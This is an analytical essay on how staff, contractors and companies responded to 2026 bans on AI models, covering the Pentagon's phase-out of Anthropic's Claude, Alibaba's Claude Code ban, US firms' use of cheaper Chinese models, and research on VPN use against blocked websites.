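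On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports. Federal law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. The government had not used the label in this way before. Hegseth also let Anthropic keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the department moved to other suppliers.

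Accounts give different dates for the designation because it came in stages. Hegseth announced it on February 27, and a Reuters report in Air Force Times dates the designation itself to March 3. Anthropic received the Pentagon's letter on March 4, according to Rozouvan and Barton in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, and the Pentagon made a public statement on March 5.

The deadline for removing Claude also moved. Six months from Hegseth's announcement was August 27. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave offices 180 days, which moved the deadline to September 2. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second memo from Davies, dated April 2, that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to September 29. The second memo was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". A federal court had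 ruled for Anthropic a week earlier, which may be why Davies dropped the phrase.

Davies could also exempt an office from the deadline. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) quotes her conditions: the work had to be critical and directly support national security operations, and there had to be "no viable alternative". The office also had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. CBS News reports that only Davies could grant an exemption. It is unclear how many she granted.

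These exemptions were meant for the offices with the most to lose by giving up Claude. An office with no usable substitute could ask for permission instead of breaking the rule, so even if nobody at the Pentagon evaded the ban, that would not prove that staff would obey when no substitute existed.

### What the ban covered

Hegseth's February post forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, effective immediately. The letter Anthropic received was narrower and, by Amodei's account, applied only where customers used Claude as a direct part of a military contract (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Microsoft's lawyers decided that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. Davies's March memo also limited the ban to work on Pentagon contracts and gave contractors 180 days. A supplier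 that used Claude for its own payroll software in April therefore defied Hegseth's post but did not evade the ban as his department applied it.

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two separate laws. The federal district court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction in Anthropic's favour on March 26. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of that court struck down one of the two designations and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that she left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, because any customer may reject a supplier's terms.

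On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. The Congressional Research Service wrote that this refusal undid the San Francisco injunction, but the two courts were ruling on designations made under different laws. On September 25, the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found it reasonable for Hegseth to worry that a restricted model might shut down during an operation. Anthropic said it was considering an appeal to the full court.

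The September ruling left the Pentagon's ban in force, while Lin's ruling had lifted the wider ban. A civilian agency that used Claude while her ruling stood was not breaking a ban, even though Trump had told it in February to stop.

The administration also sent its own staff mixed signals. On September 2 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic." A day later Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, replied that the company was still a designated risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). This gave anyone who was delaying in the hope of a settlement some reason to keep hoping.

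### What staff and contractors did during the phase-out

The military used Claude in the war with Iran, which began just after the February announcement. This broke no rule, because the order gave the military six months to stop using Claude, although *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) presents it as battlefield use of a banned product. Officials did not hide it either. Michael told CBS News that the department relied on Claude to summarise documents and organise logistics. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving the Iran operations to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

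Many of the staff, former officials and contractors who spoke to Reuters thought Claude was better than the alternatives. One IT contractor called it "the best" and complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The contractor also said career IT staff hated the order because they had only just got military users comfortable with AI. Developers did not want to lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data. A senior official acknowledged the developers' frustration but thought they should not have relied on a single tool.

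Some of these people were openly stalling. A Pentagon technologist said that staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows (series of automated tasks). The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay the phase-out, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Contractors were considering whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. The people who stalled were using time that the order gave them. However, the Pentagon had told contractors to report how much they relied on Anthropic and to begin winding down, so a contractor that did nothing at all might have broken that instruction.

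Others gave up Claude early. The Marine Corps said on March 20 that it would not use Claude in Maven, the intelligence and targeting platform that Palantir supplies to the military. Lockheed Martin promised to follow the order and expected little disruption, because it did not depend on any single AI supplier. At some Pentagon offices, staff went back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. An official told Reuters that people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", though the official thought the change wasteful.

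The return to Excel is the best evidence in this case that a ban can hold against a large advantage, since staff had replaced an AI model with no AI at all for those tasks. But they may have complied only because they had no way to disobey. Classified networks are cut off from the internet, so once an office has removed Claude from one, its staff cannot open a private account there.

### Delay can pay even when the models are equal

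An organisation that already uses a model loses more by obeying a ban than one that has never used it. It has to rebuild whatever it built on the old model, on top of any difference in quality. At Palantir, parts of Maven depended on prompts and workflows made with Claude Code. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing military system could take 12 to 18 months.

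These switching costs can make it worth waiting if the ban might end. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office would have to spend $2 million to rebuild its systems and sees a 30% chance that the dispute ends before the deadline. Waiting saves it $600,000 on average. But if the dispute doesn't end in time, the office must rebuild in a hurry, which costs an extra $300,000. At a 70% chance, that adds $210,000 on average. The net saving from waiting is $390,000, even if the new model is exactly as good as Claude.

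So the delay does not show that Claude was much better, although many of the people who delayed believed it was. The same explanation fits those who complied early. Lockheed could switch easily because it already used several suppliers, while the offices that had built the most on Claude had the most to gain from waiting.

Some warnings about the difficulty of switching proved too pessimistic. On September 10, a little over six months after Hegseth's announcement, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified use had moved to other models. He said Palantir's work on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael was defending his own policy and gave only a rough figure, but if he was approximately right, the move took far less time than Saunders expected for certification alone. People who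 like a tool may overstate how hard it would be to replace, so their estimates of the capability gap should also be treated with caution.

### How the substitutes improved

Until shortly before the ban, the Pentagon had no permitted substitute for Claude in some of its most sensitive work. Claude had been the only AI system that could run in the department's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had a deal to put its models on classified networks. Scientific American reports that OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms and then hastily added limits on surveillance much like those Anthropic had wanted. xAI also agreed to supply models for classified work.

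By September, Michael said that soldiers using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. He had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, so he is not neutral, and he gave no test results. This does not necessarily contradict the contractor who complained about Grok in the spring, because a model can be both fast and inconsistent, and the versions had changed since then.

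The Pentagon therefore asked its staff to give up Claude for good only after other strong American models had become available. By the time the ban took full effect, the gap between Claude and the models most staff could still use was small, perhaps similar to the three points that separated Claude Fable 5.2 from GPT-6.2 Astra in December. Their compliance is weak evidence of what they would have done if left with no model, or with one that was half a year behind.

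### After September 29

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS in October that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not disrupted operations. Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, points out that Sankar was speaking as a military contractor. Sankar was well placed to know about Maven, but less so about every other office, and a company that depends on Pentagon contracts has little reason to report that its customer missed a deadline. His statement makes widespread official use after September 29 unlikely, but it can't rule out exempted use or quiet use by a few people.

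Before the deadline, an unnamed US official told Vincent about paying for Claude at home and doing work in 20 minutes that would take four hours on government systems. The remark is too vague to count as evasion, because the official may have meant private projects, which the ban did not cover. If the official meant government work, it may have broken the department's rules, depending on the information involved.

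The official's estimate is still one of the few figures anyone has given for the size of the advantage. Taken literally, it means Claude at home was twelve times as fast. Much of that difference came from the setup. The official complained that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, offered no way to connect other software, build agents or work inside an email inbox. ChatGPT at home might have been almost as fast as Claude. An employer that provides a good model in a form that is awkward to use can create a large gap without banning anything, and staff who want to avoid the employer's platform may not care much which company's model they use instead.

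### The employee's share of the gain

The break-even formula treats the organisation as one decision-maker, but an employee who breaks an employer's ban takes most of the risk and receives only part of the gain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an analyst's work is worth $120,000 a year and that Claude would save 10% of that, or $12,000, compared with the permitted model. Most of the saving goes to the employer as extra output. The analyst keeps perhaps a quarter, or $3,000, by finishing early or earning a better review. If losing the job and the security clearance would cost the analyst $400,000, using Claude is worth the risk only if the yearly chance of being caught is below 0.75%.

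At a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $20,000. Claude would have to save $80,000 of work for a quarter of the gain to cover that, so the break-even gap is 67% of output. The firm in the first section kept all of the gain and broke even at a gap of 8% when its chance of detection was 50%.

The official's estimate of four hours cut to 20 minutes is a time saving of about 92%. Even with a saving that large, such tasks would have to fill nearly three quarters of the analyst's job before using the forbidden model was worth the risk. This assumes that the analyst weighs the risk correctly. People who think that nobody checks, or who do not know the rule, will use a forbidden model for a much smaller advantage.

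Contractors keep more of the gain, but they can also lose more. Palantir's Maven contracts with the Pentagon and other national security agencies have a potential value of over $1 billion, so a 1% chance of losing them all would be an expected loss of more than $10 million. The Pentagon also set up an official website where contractors had to report compliance, so one that secretly kept Claude in its military work would probably have had to make a false statement to its customer, which is riskier than staying silent.

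### Alibaba's ban on Claude Code

Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code from July 10, 2026, and directed them to Qoder, its own coding tool. Anthropic's terms already barred Alibaba because it is Chinese-owned, so any employee using Claude Code before the ban was breaking those terms. Anyone who kept using it after the ban would also be disobeying their employer, which could inspect their laptop.

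The capability gap between Claude Code and Qoder was the same on July 11 as on July 9. Only the penalty for using Claude Code had changed, from a closed account to trouble at work. If Alibaba published how many of its engineers used Claude Code in the weeks before and after the change, any drop would show fairly directly how much a heavier penalty matters. Without such figures, it is unknown whether staff obeyed.

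ByteDance reimbursed Claude subscriptions, so an engineer there had little reason to fear losing their job for using it. An engineer at Alibaba with the same opinion of Claude would have had to use it secretly, so the same advantage might persuade the ByteDance engineer to use Claude but not the Alibaba engineer.

A company that bans its staff from using Claude may still have a use for it. The distillation campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba overlapped with the weeks around the ban. Alibaba may have wanted to keep its code away from Anthropic, whose tool had contained hidden code for flagging Chinese users, while people connected to the company still wanted Claude's output as training data.

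### Surveys of forbidden use at work

Surveys cover far more workplaces than these two, but they rarely distinguish AI tools that an employer has forbidden from those it has not approved. A tool may be unapproved only because nobody has given permission for it, or because the employer has no policy at all. Surveys of "shadow AI", a popular term for AI use that the employer has not approved, often count both forbidden and unapproved tools, so their figures can include people who are not evading a ban.

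The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked the answers to official employment records. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they found that 83% of workers used AI chatbots where employers encouraged it, against 47% where employers did not. The 47% may include workers whose employers allowed chatbots without encouraging them, so it does not measure how many people broke bans. Their earlier paper, *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (2024), is more relevant to bans. It found that workers thought ChatGPT could save them a lot of time, but employers' restrictions often kept them from using it. So at least some people obey even when they believe the forbidden tool would help them a good deal.

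*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, seems to show the opposite. It surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and almost half of the employees who used AI admitted using it in ways that broke company policy. But these violations include putting sensitive company information into public chatbots, which employees may do with a tool that their employer allows for other purposes. The share who used a forbidden model was therefore probably lower.

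Both studies rely on workers' self-reports. Some workers will hide a breach even in an anonymous survey, and others will report one because they misunderstand their employer's policy. Surveys by companies that sell monitoring or security software deserve more suspicion, because these companies profit when employers worry about hidden use and can get a higher figure by asking about "unapproved" tools. Even an accurate count would not reveal the break-even gap unless it also recorded which tools the employer offered instead.

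### Advantage, cost, penalty and share

Nobody has published a measurement of Claude's advantage in Pentagon work. Claude was at first the only model on classified systems, so the alternative was no model at all. By September its advantage was small or even negative, if Michael is right. At Alibaba, the relevant advantage was Claude Code's over Qoder, which is also unmeasured. Price probably mattered little to staff at either organisation, because employers usually pay for the tools.

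An ordinary user on a classified network has almost no way to evade the ban, but for unclassified work they need only a home computer and a Claude subscription. An Alibaba engineer also has to get past Anthropic's own restrictions.

The chance of being caught using Claude is unknown at both the Pentagon and Alibaba. Pentagon employees who are caught could lose their careers, and contractors could lose their military business. Any penalty for Alibaba staff who break the ban is unknown.

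The share of staff who evaded the ban is also unknown. The 10% of classified use that remained on Claude on September 10 was within the deadline, so it does not count as evasion.

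## American companies and cheaper Chinese models

Private companies in the United States may lawfully use Chinese AI models, so those that do are not evading a ban. Their choices are still relevant because these companies usually want a lower price rather than a better model, and because they are going against the wishes of officials who may restrict such use later. A company that turns down a Chinese model while it is lawful is unlikely to break the law to get it on the same terms. The share of companies that would evade a ban would therefore be no larger than the share that uses these models now, as long as prices and quality stayed the same.

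### What American law forbids

The October rule for civilian agencies applies to a single developer, DeepSeek. In an order dated July 24, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told the agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them immediately or ask for an exception, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. DHS warned that prompts could carry sensitive data to China, where the authorities have wide powers to inspect private companies' servers, and that the models might contain malware. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. If DHS counted from July 24, that period ended about four weeks before it made the order public on October 19.

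The order does not stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). But the law firm PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* describes a standard contract clause that bars federal contractors from supplying a product covered by such an order, or using one to perform the contract. A company that writes software for the Department of Agriculture could not build it on DeepSeek, but the clause does not stop the company from using DeepSeek for a private customer.

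In December 2025 Congress passed a defence act that gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer. The act also bars contractors from using that AI in their work on Pentagon contracts. Contractors must avoid other Chinese developers' models only if the Secretary of Defense issues guidance against them (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*).

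Summaries of the act tend to leave out this condition. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a ban on AI from China in general, and the law firm Freshfields, in *AI Supply Chain and Security*, reads the contractor ban almost as broadly. A cautious contractor who relied on either summary would give up Alibaba's Qwen models, although the act does not require this. Freshfields also expects contractors to have to certify that they comply. A false certificate could lead to a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its loss.

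The Pentagon lists Alibaba as a Chinese military company and has been barred from contracting with it directly since June 30, 2026, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Alibaba denies any military ties. The law that created the list imposed no immediate consequences on a listed company's customers, but Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, warns that those customers may have problems under federal contracting rules.

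State governments began restricting DeepSeek in early 2025 (Inside Global Tech, *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek*, 2025). The federal rules don't stop a hotel chain or a software company with no government contracts from using any Chinese model.

### Who uses Chinese models, and for what

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, investigated corporate use of Chinese AI in 2026 and wrote to several companies. Reuters described three of these companies, and a government website that used an Alibaba model, in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), by Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, mentions the startup Lindy.

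| User | Model | What it does | Reported saving | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Qwen | Powers the customer service agent | Unknown | US-based providers |
| Anysphere | Kimi | Serves as the base of Composer 2, a model in the coding tool Cursor | Unknown | Unknown |
| DoorDash | Kimi | Handles some tasks in an internal system | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lindy | DeepSeek | Took over all the traffic that Claude had handled | Several million dollars | Unknown |
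| US government website | An Alibaba model | Searches proposed federal regulations | Unknown | Unknown |

Only Lindy's saving has a figure, which is given without a time period or the size of the original bill. Lindy and Anysphere sell AI products, so models probably make up a large part of their costs. A cheaper model can therefore affect their profits much more than Airbnb's, because Airbnb's AI bill is presumably small relative to its revenue.

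Airbnb and DoorDash appear to use Chinese models for limited jobs. Airbnb said that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that approved American providers host the Chinese ones, which keeps its data separate. This addresses the worry about prompts going to China, but not Moolenaar's concern that a Chinese model carries risks even on an American company's own servers.

Airbnb gave this statement in November, after the chairmen had written to it, and did not promise to stop using Qwen. So its savings, whatever their size, were enough to outweigh a congressional inquiry. The inquiry may still have influenced how much Airbnb uses Qwen, or at least how it describes that use. The DHS order names DeepSeek and not Alibaba, so the government website did not break it, but the website shows that official disapproval had not reached every government office.

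### What OpenRouter's figures leave out

Usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, seem to show a rapid move away from the big American developers. By Taboga's estimates, closed models (those without downloadable weights) from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of January 2025 and 62% a year later. By July 2026 their share had dropped to 23%. Chinese models took the top three places in October, according to Reuters.

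The four American companies' share of use fell, but few customers need to have left them. Between January and July 2026, weekly use of their closed models nearly tripled, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens, while use of all other models rose from 2.9 to 44.8 trillion. Much of the growth in the other models' use may have come from new bulk work that nobody would have paid an American company's prices for.

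A company's share of tokens can also differ from its share of spending, because models have different prices. In mid-2025, closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models $0.23. If those prices had still held in July 2026, and all the remaining traffic had gone to open models, the four companies would have received about 70% of the spending with 23% of the tokens.

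The sample leaves out companies that buy directly from a developer or through their usual cloud provider, as large firms often do. It also leaves out people who pay for subscriptions such as ChatGPT. These omissions probably make American models look less popular than they are. But the sample also misses companies that run Chinese models such as Qwen on their own servers. OpenRouter's customers are not all American, and Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, notes that Chinese open models are popular in China and in many developing countries. The figures therefore don't show what share of American companies uses Chinese models.

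### How token prices overstate the saving

By Gordon's figures, a million tokens of output in June 2026 cost $3.48 from DeepSeek V4 Pro and $50 from Claude Fable 5, a fourteenfold difference. Part of the higher price is for a better model, since V4 was roughly level with American models released in February and March.

Token prices can mislead even when two models are about equally good. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, looked like a smaller bargain of the same kind. Taboga compared its posted price with its speed and with the cost of running the whole set of tests in the Artificial Analysis index:

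| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second | Cost of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | 32.9 | $2,437 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | 68.7 | $3,443 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | 73.4 | $5,631 |
| Grok 4.5 | $6.00 | 52.0 | $640 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 input, $4.40 output | 176.8 | $712 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but running the tests on K3 cost only 29% less. One reason is that K3 produced about 130 million tokens on the tests, twice the median for other models. The saving over Claude Fable 5 was likewise 70% by token price but 57% on the tests. K3 was only about 10% cheaper than Sol by the cost per task that Artificial Analysis gave in July, so the 29% depends on how one adds up the tests. A buyer who could accept a slightly weaker model would have saved far more with Grok 4.5, which is American.

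K3 is also slower, taking about ten minutes to produce 20,000 tokens of output when Sol takes about five. If a programmer earning $60 an hour has nothing else to do while waiting, the extra five minutes cost about $5, which is more than the 30 cents K3 saves in output fees. For a job that runs overnight, speed hardly matters, so K3 is still cheaper.

Taboga concludes that K3 had no clear advantage over the leading closed models in capability per dollar. A company that switched to it from Sol in July to save money may have overestimated the saving. As with the relays, buyers can act on an expected advantage that is larger than the one they get.

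One developer estimated that an hour of assisted coding cost about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. The price gap is twentyfold, but switching to DeepSeek saves only about $9.50 an hour. If a programmer's time is worth $60 an hour, an American model that made them 16% more productive would be worth the extra money. This helps explain why Airbnb can use a Chinese model for customer service while a company with expensive programmers might refuse one for coding.

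### Whether a later ban is worth fearing

Companies knew by July 2026 that officials might restrict their use of Chinese models. *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026) reported that the government was unhappy about companies turning to these models to cut costs. Whether the risk of restrictions should deter a company depends on how quickly the savings would cover the cost of switching.

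In a hypothetical example, a company spends $1 million a year on an American model and could save 60% by switching to a Chinese one. Switching would cost $150,000, and switching back after a ban would cost the same. The savings would cover both costs in six months. Even if a ban were certain to come in a year, the company would be $300,000 better off by switching now, and it would still come out ahead with any saving above 30%. A company that spends $200,000 a year and faces the same switching costs would need two and a half years to recover them, so fear of a ban could reasonably stop it from switching.

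This assumes that companies can move back at a known price. Those that have adapted a model to their own data, or built a product on it as Anysphere did, would have more to rebuild. Lower prices also do not meet every buyer's needs. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want a supplier that accepts legal liability, and Taboga points out that downloaded weights do not come with one.

Access to American models can also be interrupted. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop offering Claude Fable 5 and its stronger model Mythos to foreign nationals, and in response Anthropic suspended both for everyone. Gordon reports that the episode was expected to push users towards open models. China may cut off supply too. In October it proposed limits on exports of certain advanced models, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*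 (2026). A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever either government does, but it may get no updates.

### The policies under discussion in 2026

Supporters of restrictions often compare Chinese AI to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the select committee on China, recalls that Congress's intelligence committee warned about Huawei in 2012. Small rural carriers kept buying its equipment anyway because it was cheap and worked, and the government later had to pay to remove it. The committees fear the same kind of dependence on Chinese models.

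The Huawei precedent supports their view that a warning alone does little to deter companies from buying a cheaper product. AI models may be easier to remove, however. Replacing Huawei's equipment meant taking it out of working networks, whereas a company that rents Qwen from a cloud provider can often rent another model from the same provider.

According to Aaj TV's *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026), a US government committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Commerce Department's Entity List in 2025, but the administration held back that listing and more than 100 others to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The list restricts exports to the firms on it, so a listing would make it harder for DeepSeek to buy American technology. It would not by itself forbid American companies to run a model that DeepSeek has already published. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent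 has also raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese developers found to have stolen American technology through distillation.

A bill called the No Adversarial AI Act would extend the procurement ban on DeepSeek to AI from any developer in a country that the United States treats as an adversary. Congress had not passed it by August. Inside Global Tech warned in 2025 that regulators could apply a DeepSeek ban to all federal contractors, perhaps even those that sell the government ordinary commercial goods.

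The mildest proposal is to make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed it, three people told Reuters. The aim is to discourage use without a ban that would anger industry or Beijing. In November it was unclear whether the proposal had much support inside the administration. Moolenaar welcomed it as a step towards managing the risks. The Chinese embassy objected that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances".

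Disclosure could be a heavier penalty than it sounds, at least for a well-known company. Suppose a company has $1 billion in annual sales, makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, and saves $1 million a year by using a Chinese model. If the notice drives away one customer in 200, the company loses about $5 million in sales and $1 million in profit, which cancels the saving. A company that sells software to other businesses might lose no customers, particularly if its customers want low prices and its competitors have posted the same notice.

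Most American AI developers oppose restrictions, and in July they signed an open letter with Nvidia and other technology companies. By Taboga's account, the signatories warned that broad bans would deny companies cheap models, weaken competition and slow the spread of AI. Nvidia, for one, has an interest in the outcome because it sells the chips that run open models. But the American developers' objection is more persuasive because they compete with Chinese developers and might have been expected to welcome a ban.

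Taboga favours rules that distinguish a Chinese company's online service from a copy of its model that an American company runs itself. The House committees believe that no American open-weight model offers the price and performance customers demand, and they want the United States to build one. A company that needs to run the model on its own machines can't use a closed model, however cheap it is. A good American open-weight model would reduce the gain from breaking a ban, so it might prevent more evasion than a larger fine would.

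### Why a ban on open-weight models would be hard to enforce

An employer or a government can detect use of DeepSeek's own service by looking for traffic to DeepSeek's servers. A company that downloads the weights and runs the model on its own machines sends no such traffic. It has no account that could be closed, and DeepSeek does not know that it is a user.

Companies may also use a Chinese model without knowing it. A software supplier can train a Chinese open-weight model further on its own data, rename it and sell it as part of a larger program. The DHS order covers such products, but an agency can only remove the ones it has identified. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

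Investigators could try to identify the model behind a product by comparing its answers with those of known models, as researchers did when they audited Chinese relays. But further training changes how a model answers and could make it harder to recognise. The method also requires access to the model, so outsiders could use it on Airbnb's customer service agent but not on an internal system like DoorDash's.

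Many users would still be easy to find, because running a large model takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each, its weights would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, which requires a cluster of expensive chips. Most companies would rather rent such a model from a hosting provider, and a government could order American providers to stop offering it. Users of small models would be harder to find, because a company can run one on a single machine.

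A ban would stop most use of the models on rented hardware, but companies with their own hardware could still choose to break it. Their staff could report them, which would be a particular risk for a contractor that had signed a false certificate. For a private company with a few trusted engineers, the chance of detection might be very low. If the company was already running the model before the ban, continuing to use it would also take little effort.

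A company's reason to break the ban could fade, however. If it could not safely obtain new versions of the banned model, its copy would stay the same while permitted models became better and cheaper. By December, for example, a company that had hidden a copy of GLM-5.4 could have got better results for less money from GPT-6.2 Sol, unless it needed to keep its data on its own machines.

### Advantage, cost, penalty and share

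The advantage of Chinese models was their price. In June 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost a fourteenth as much per token as Claude Fable 5, but it was weaker. In July, K3 cost 10% to 57% less than American models of similar quality, depending on the American model and the method of comparison. By December the stronger Chinese models had lost their price advantage, and only the cheapest ones still saved money on simple bulk work.

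Private companies aren't under a ban, so they pay only the ordinary costs of switching models and hosting the new one. If the government banned open-weight models, a company that wanted to keep using one would need its own hardware or a foreign host.

Private use carries no legal penalty. Companies risk scrutiny from Congress and perhaps, if the disclosure plan goes ahead, from their customers. Contractors that use DeepSeek in government work could lose the contract and face a claim for false certification. The chance of being caught is unknown.

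No private company currently evades a ban by using a Chinese model. The share of companies that use one lawfully is unknown, but it would be the upper limit on evasion if a ban came later. The number of agencies or contractors that still use DeepSeek in breach of the federal rules is also unknown.

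## Blocked websites, VPNs and the bans on ChatGPT

Researchers know far more about how people get round blocked websites than about how companies get round bans on AI models. When a government blocks a popular site, researchers can count its users just before and after the block, or compare them with people across a border who kept their access. Most of the people in these studies were private individuals looking for entertainment, but later studies looked at scientists and programmers in countries without lawful access to ChatGPT.

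People usually get round a block with a VPN, which hides the site they are visiting from the censor. Batke and Edelson, in *Evading the Locknet*, report that black-market services in China charge about $2 to $26 a month for this. The relays that sell access to Claude similarly help users get round blocks on AI models.

### Free VPNs for students in Beijing

For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018), Chen and Yang recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities in late 2015. They set aside the 331 who already had a tool for getting past China's internet censorship and offered a random two thirds of the rest a free 18-month subscription to a good one. The tool normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up.

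Only 55% of the students who received only the subscription activated it, despite repeated reminders. The others had probably not just overlooked the message, because 86% of the students who won a subscription to a Chinese video service in the same way activated it within a week. Fear does not seem to explain the low uptake either, because most of the study's participants used the tool to visit pornographic sites at least once, even though the researchers had said they logged foreign browsing.

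Nearly half of these students, then, did not find the blocked part of the internet worth a minute's work. However, the experiment left out the keenest users, the 18% of the whole sample who had already bought a tool. If 55% of the others would also use a free tool, removing the price and most of the trouble would raise the share with access from 18% to about 63%.

Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news. For four months they sent newsletters about blocked news sites, followed by quizzes that paid $2.50 for an answer found on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Encouraged students were 14 percentage points more likely to activate the VPN, and they kept reading the newspaper after the payments stopped. Students who got the free VPN without the encouragement spent almost no time on foreign news.

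The encouragement also raised the amount students would pay for a VPN by $1.05 a month, or 34%, which implies a rise from about $3 to about $4. When the free subscriptions ran out, about 23% of the encouraged students renewed at a discounted $4.50 a month. This is the closest any study in this section comes to measuring a break-even gap in money. The only thing that had changed for these students was that they had tried a blocked site. A company that has never used a forbidden AI model may likewise underestimate it, and a few weeks' trial could tempt the company more than a higher benchmark score would.

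### China's block on Instagram

On September 29, 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram without warning. Researchers sampled 419,279 Instagram posts from September and October that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. Before the block, an average of 6,368 people in the sample posted each day. Afterwards 3,376 did, or 53% as many, and all of them must have used a VPN or a similar tool.

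Some of the people who stayed on Instagram after the block probably had a VPN already, but many did not. VPN Express rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China on September 28 to the sixth the next day. The people who stayed had received more likes and comments before the block than those who left, so they had more to lose. The Open Technology Fund points out that the people who installed a VPN after the block could have done so at any time, but did so only when they lost something they were used to having.

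The Instagram block also led people to sites that China had banned years earlier. On the day of the block, the number of new Twitter accounts in a sample of posts from the mainland rose by more than 600%. Most of the newcomers followed entertainers and athletes. Once they had a VPN for Instagram, they could use it to reach Twitter too.

The same could happen with AI models. A company that has set up a foreign account and a payment route to reach one banned model can add a second with little extra effort or expense, so the second needs a much smaller advantage to be worth using. Banning one more model may also push some users to get tools that give them access to all the other banned models.

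### Ukraine's ban on VKontakte

In May 2017 the Ukrainian government ordered internet providers to block VKontakte, a Russian social network similar to Facebook, to limit Russian propaganda. Ukrainians could still legally reach it with a VPN. In *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship*, Golovchenko compared users living under the ban within 50 kilometres of the Crimean border with users in Crimea, where the ban did not apply. Activity in the two places had followed a similar trend before the ban.

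Golovchenko reported in a post for The Journal of Politics (2021) that at least 90% of the users under the ban were still logging in a month or more later. But they posted far less than before, and pro-Russian users cut back as much as pro-Ukrainian ones. Golovchenko attributes this to the VPN slowing each visit slightly, perhaps by a few seconds, and to convenience mattering more to people than their opinion of the government.

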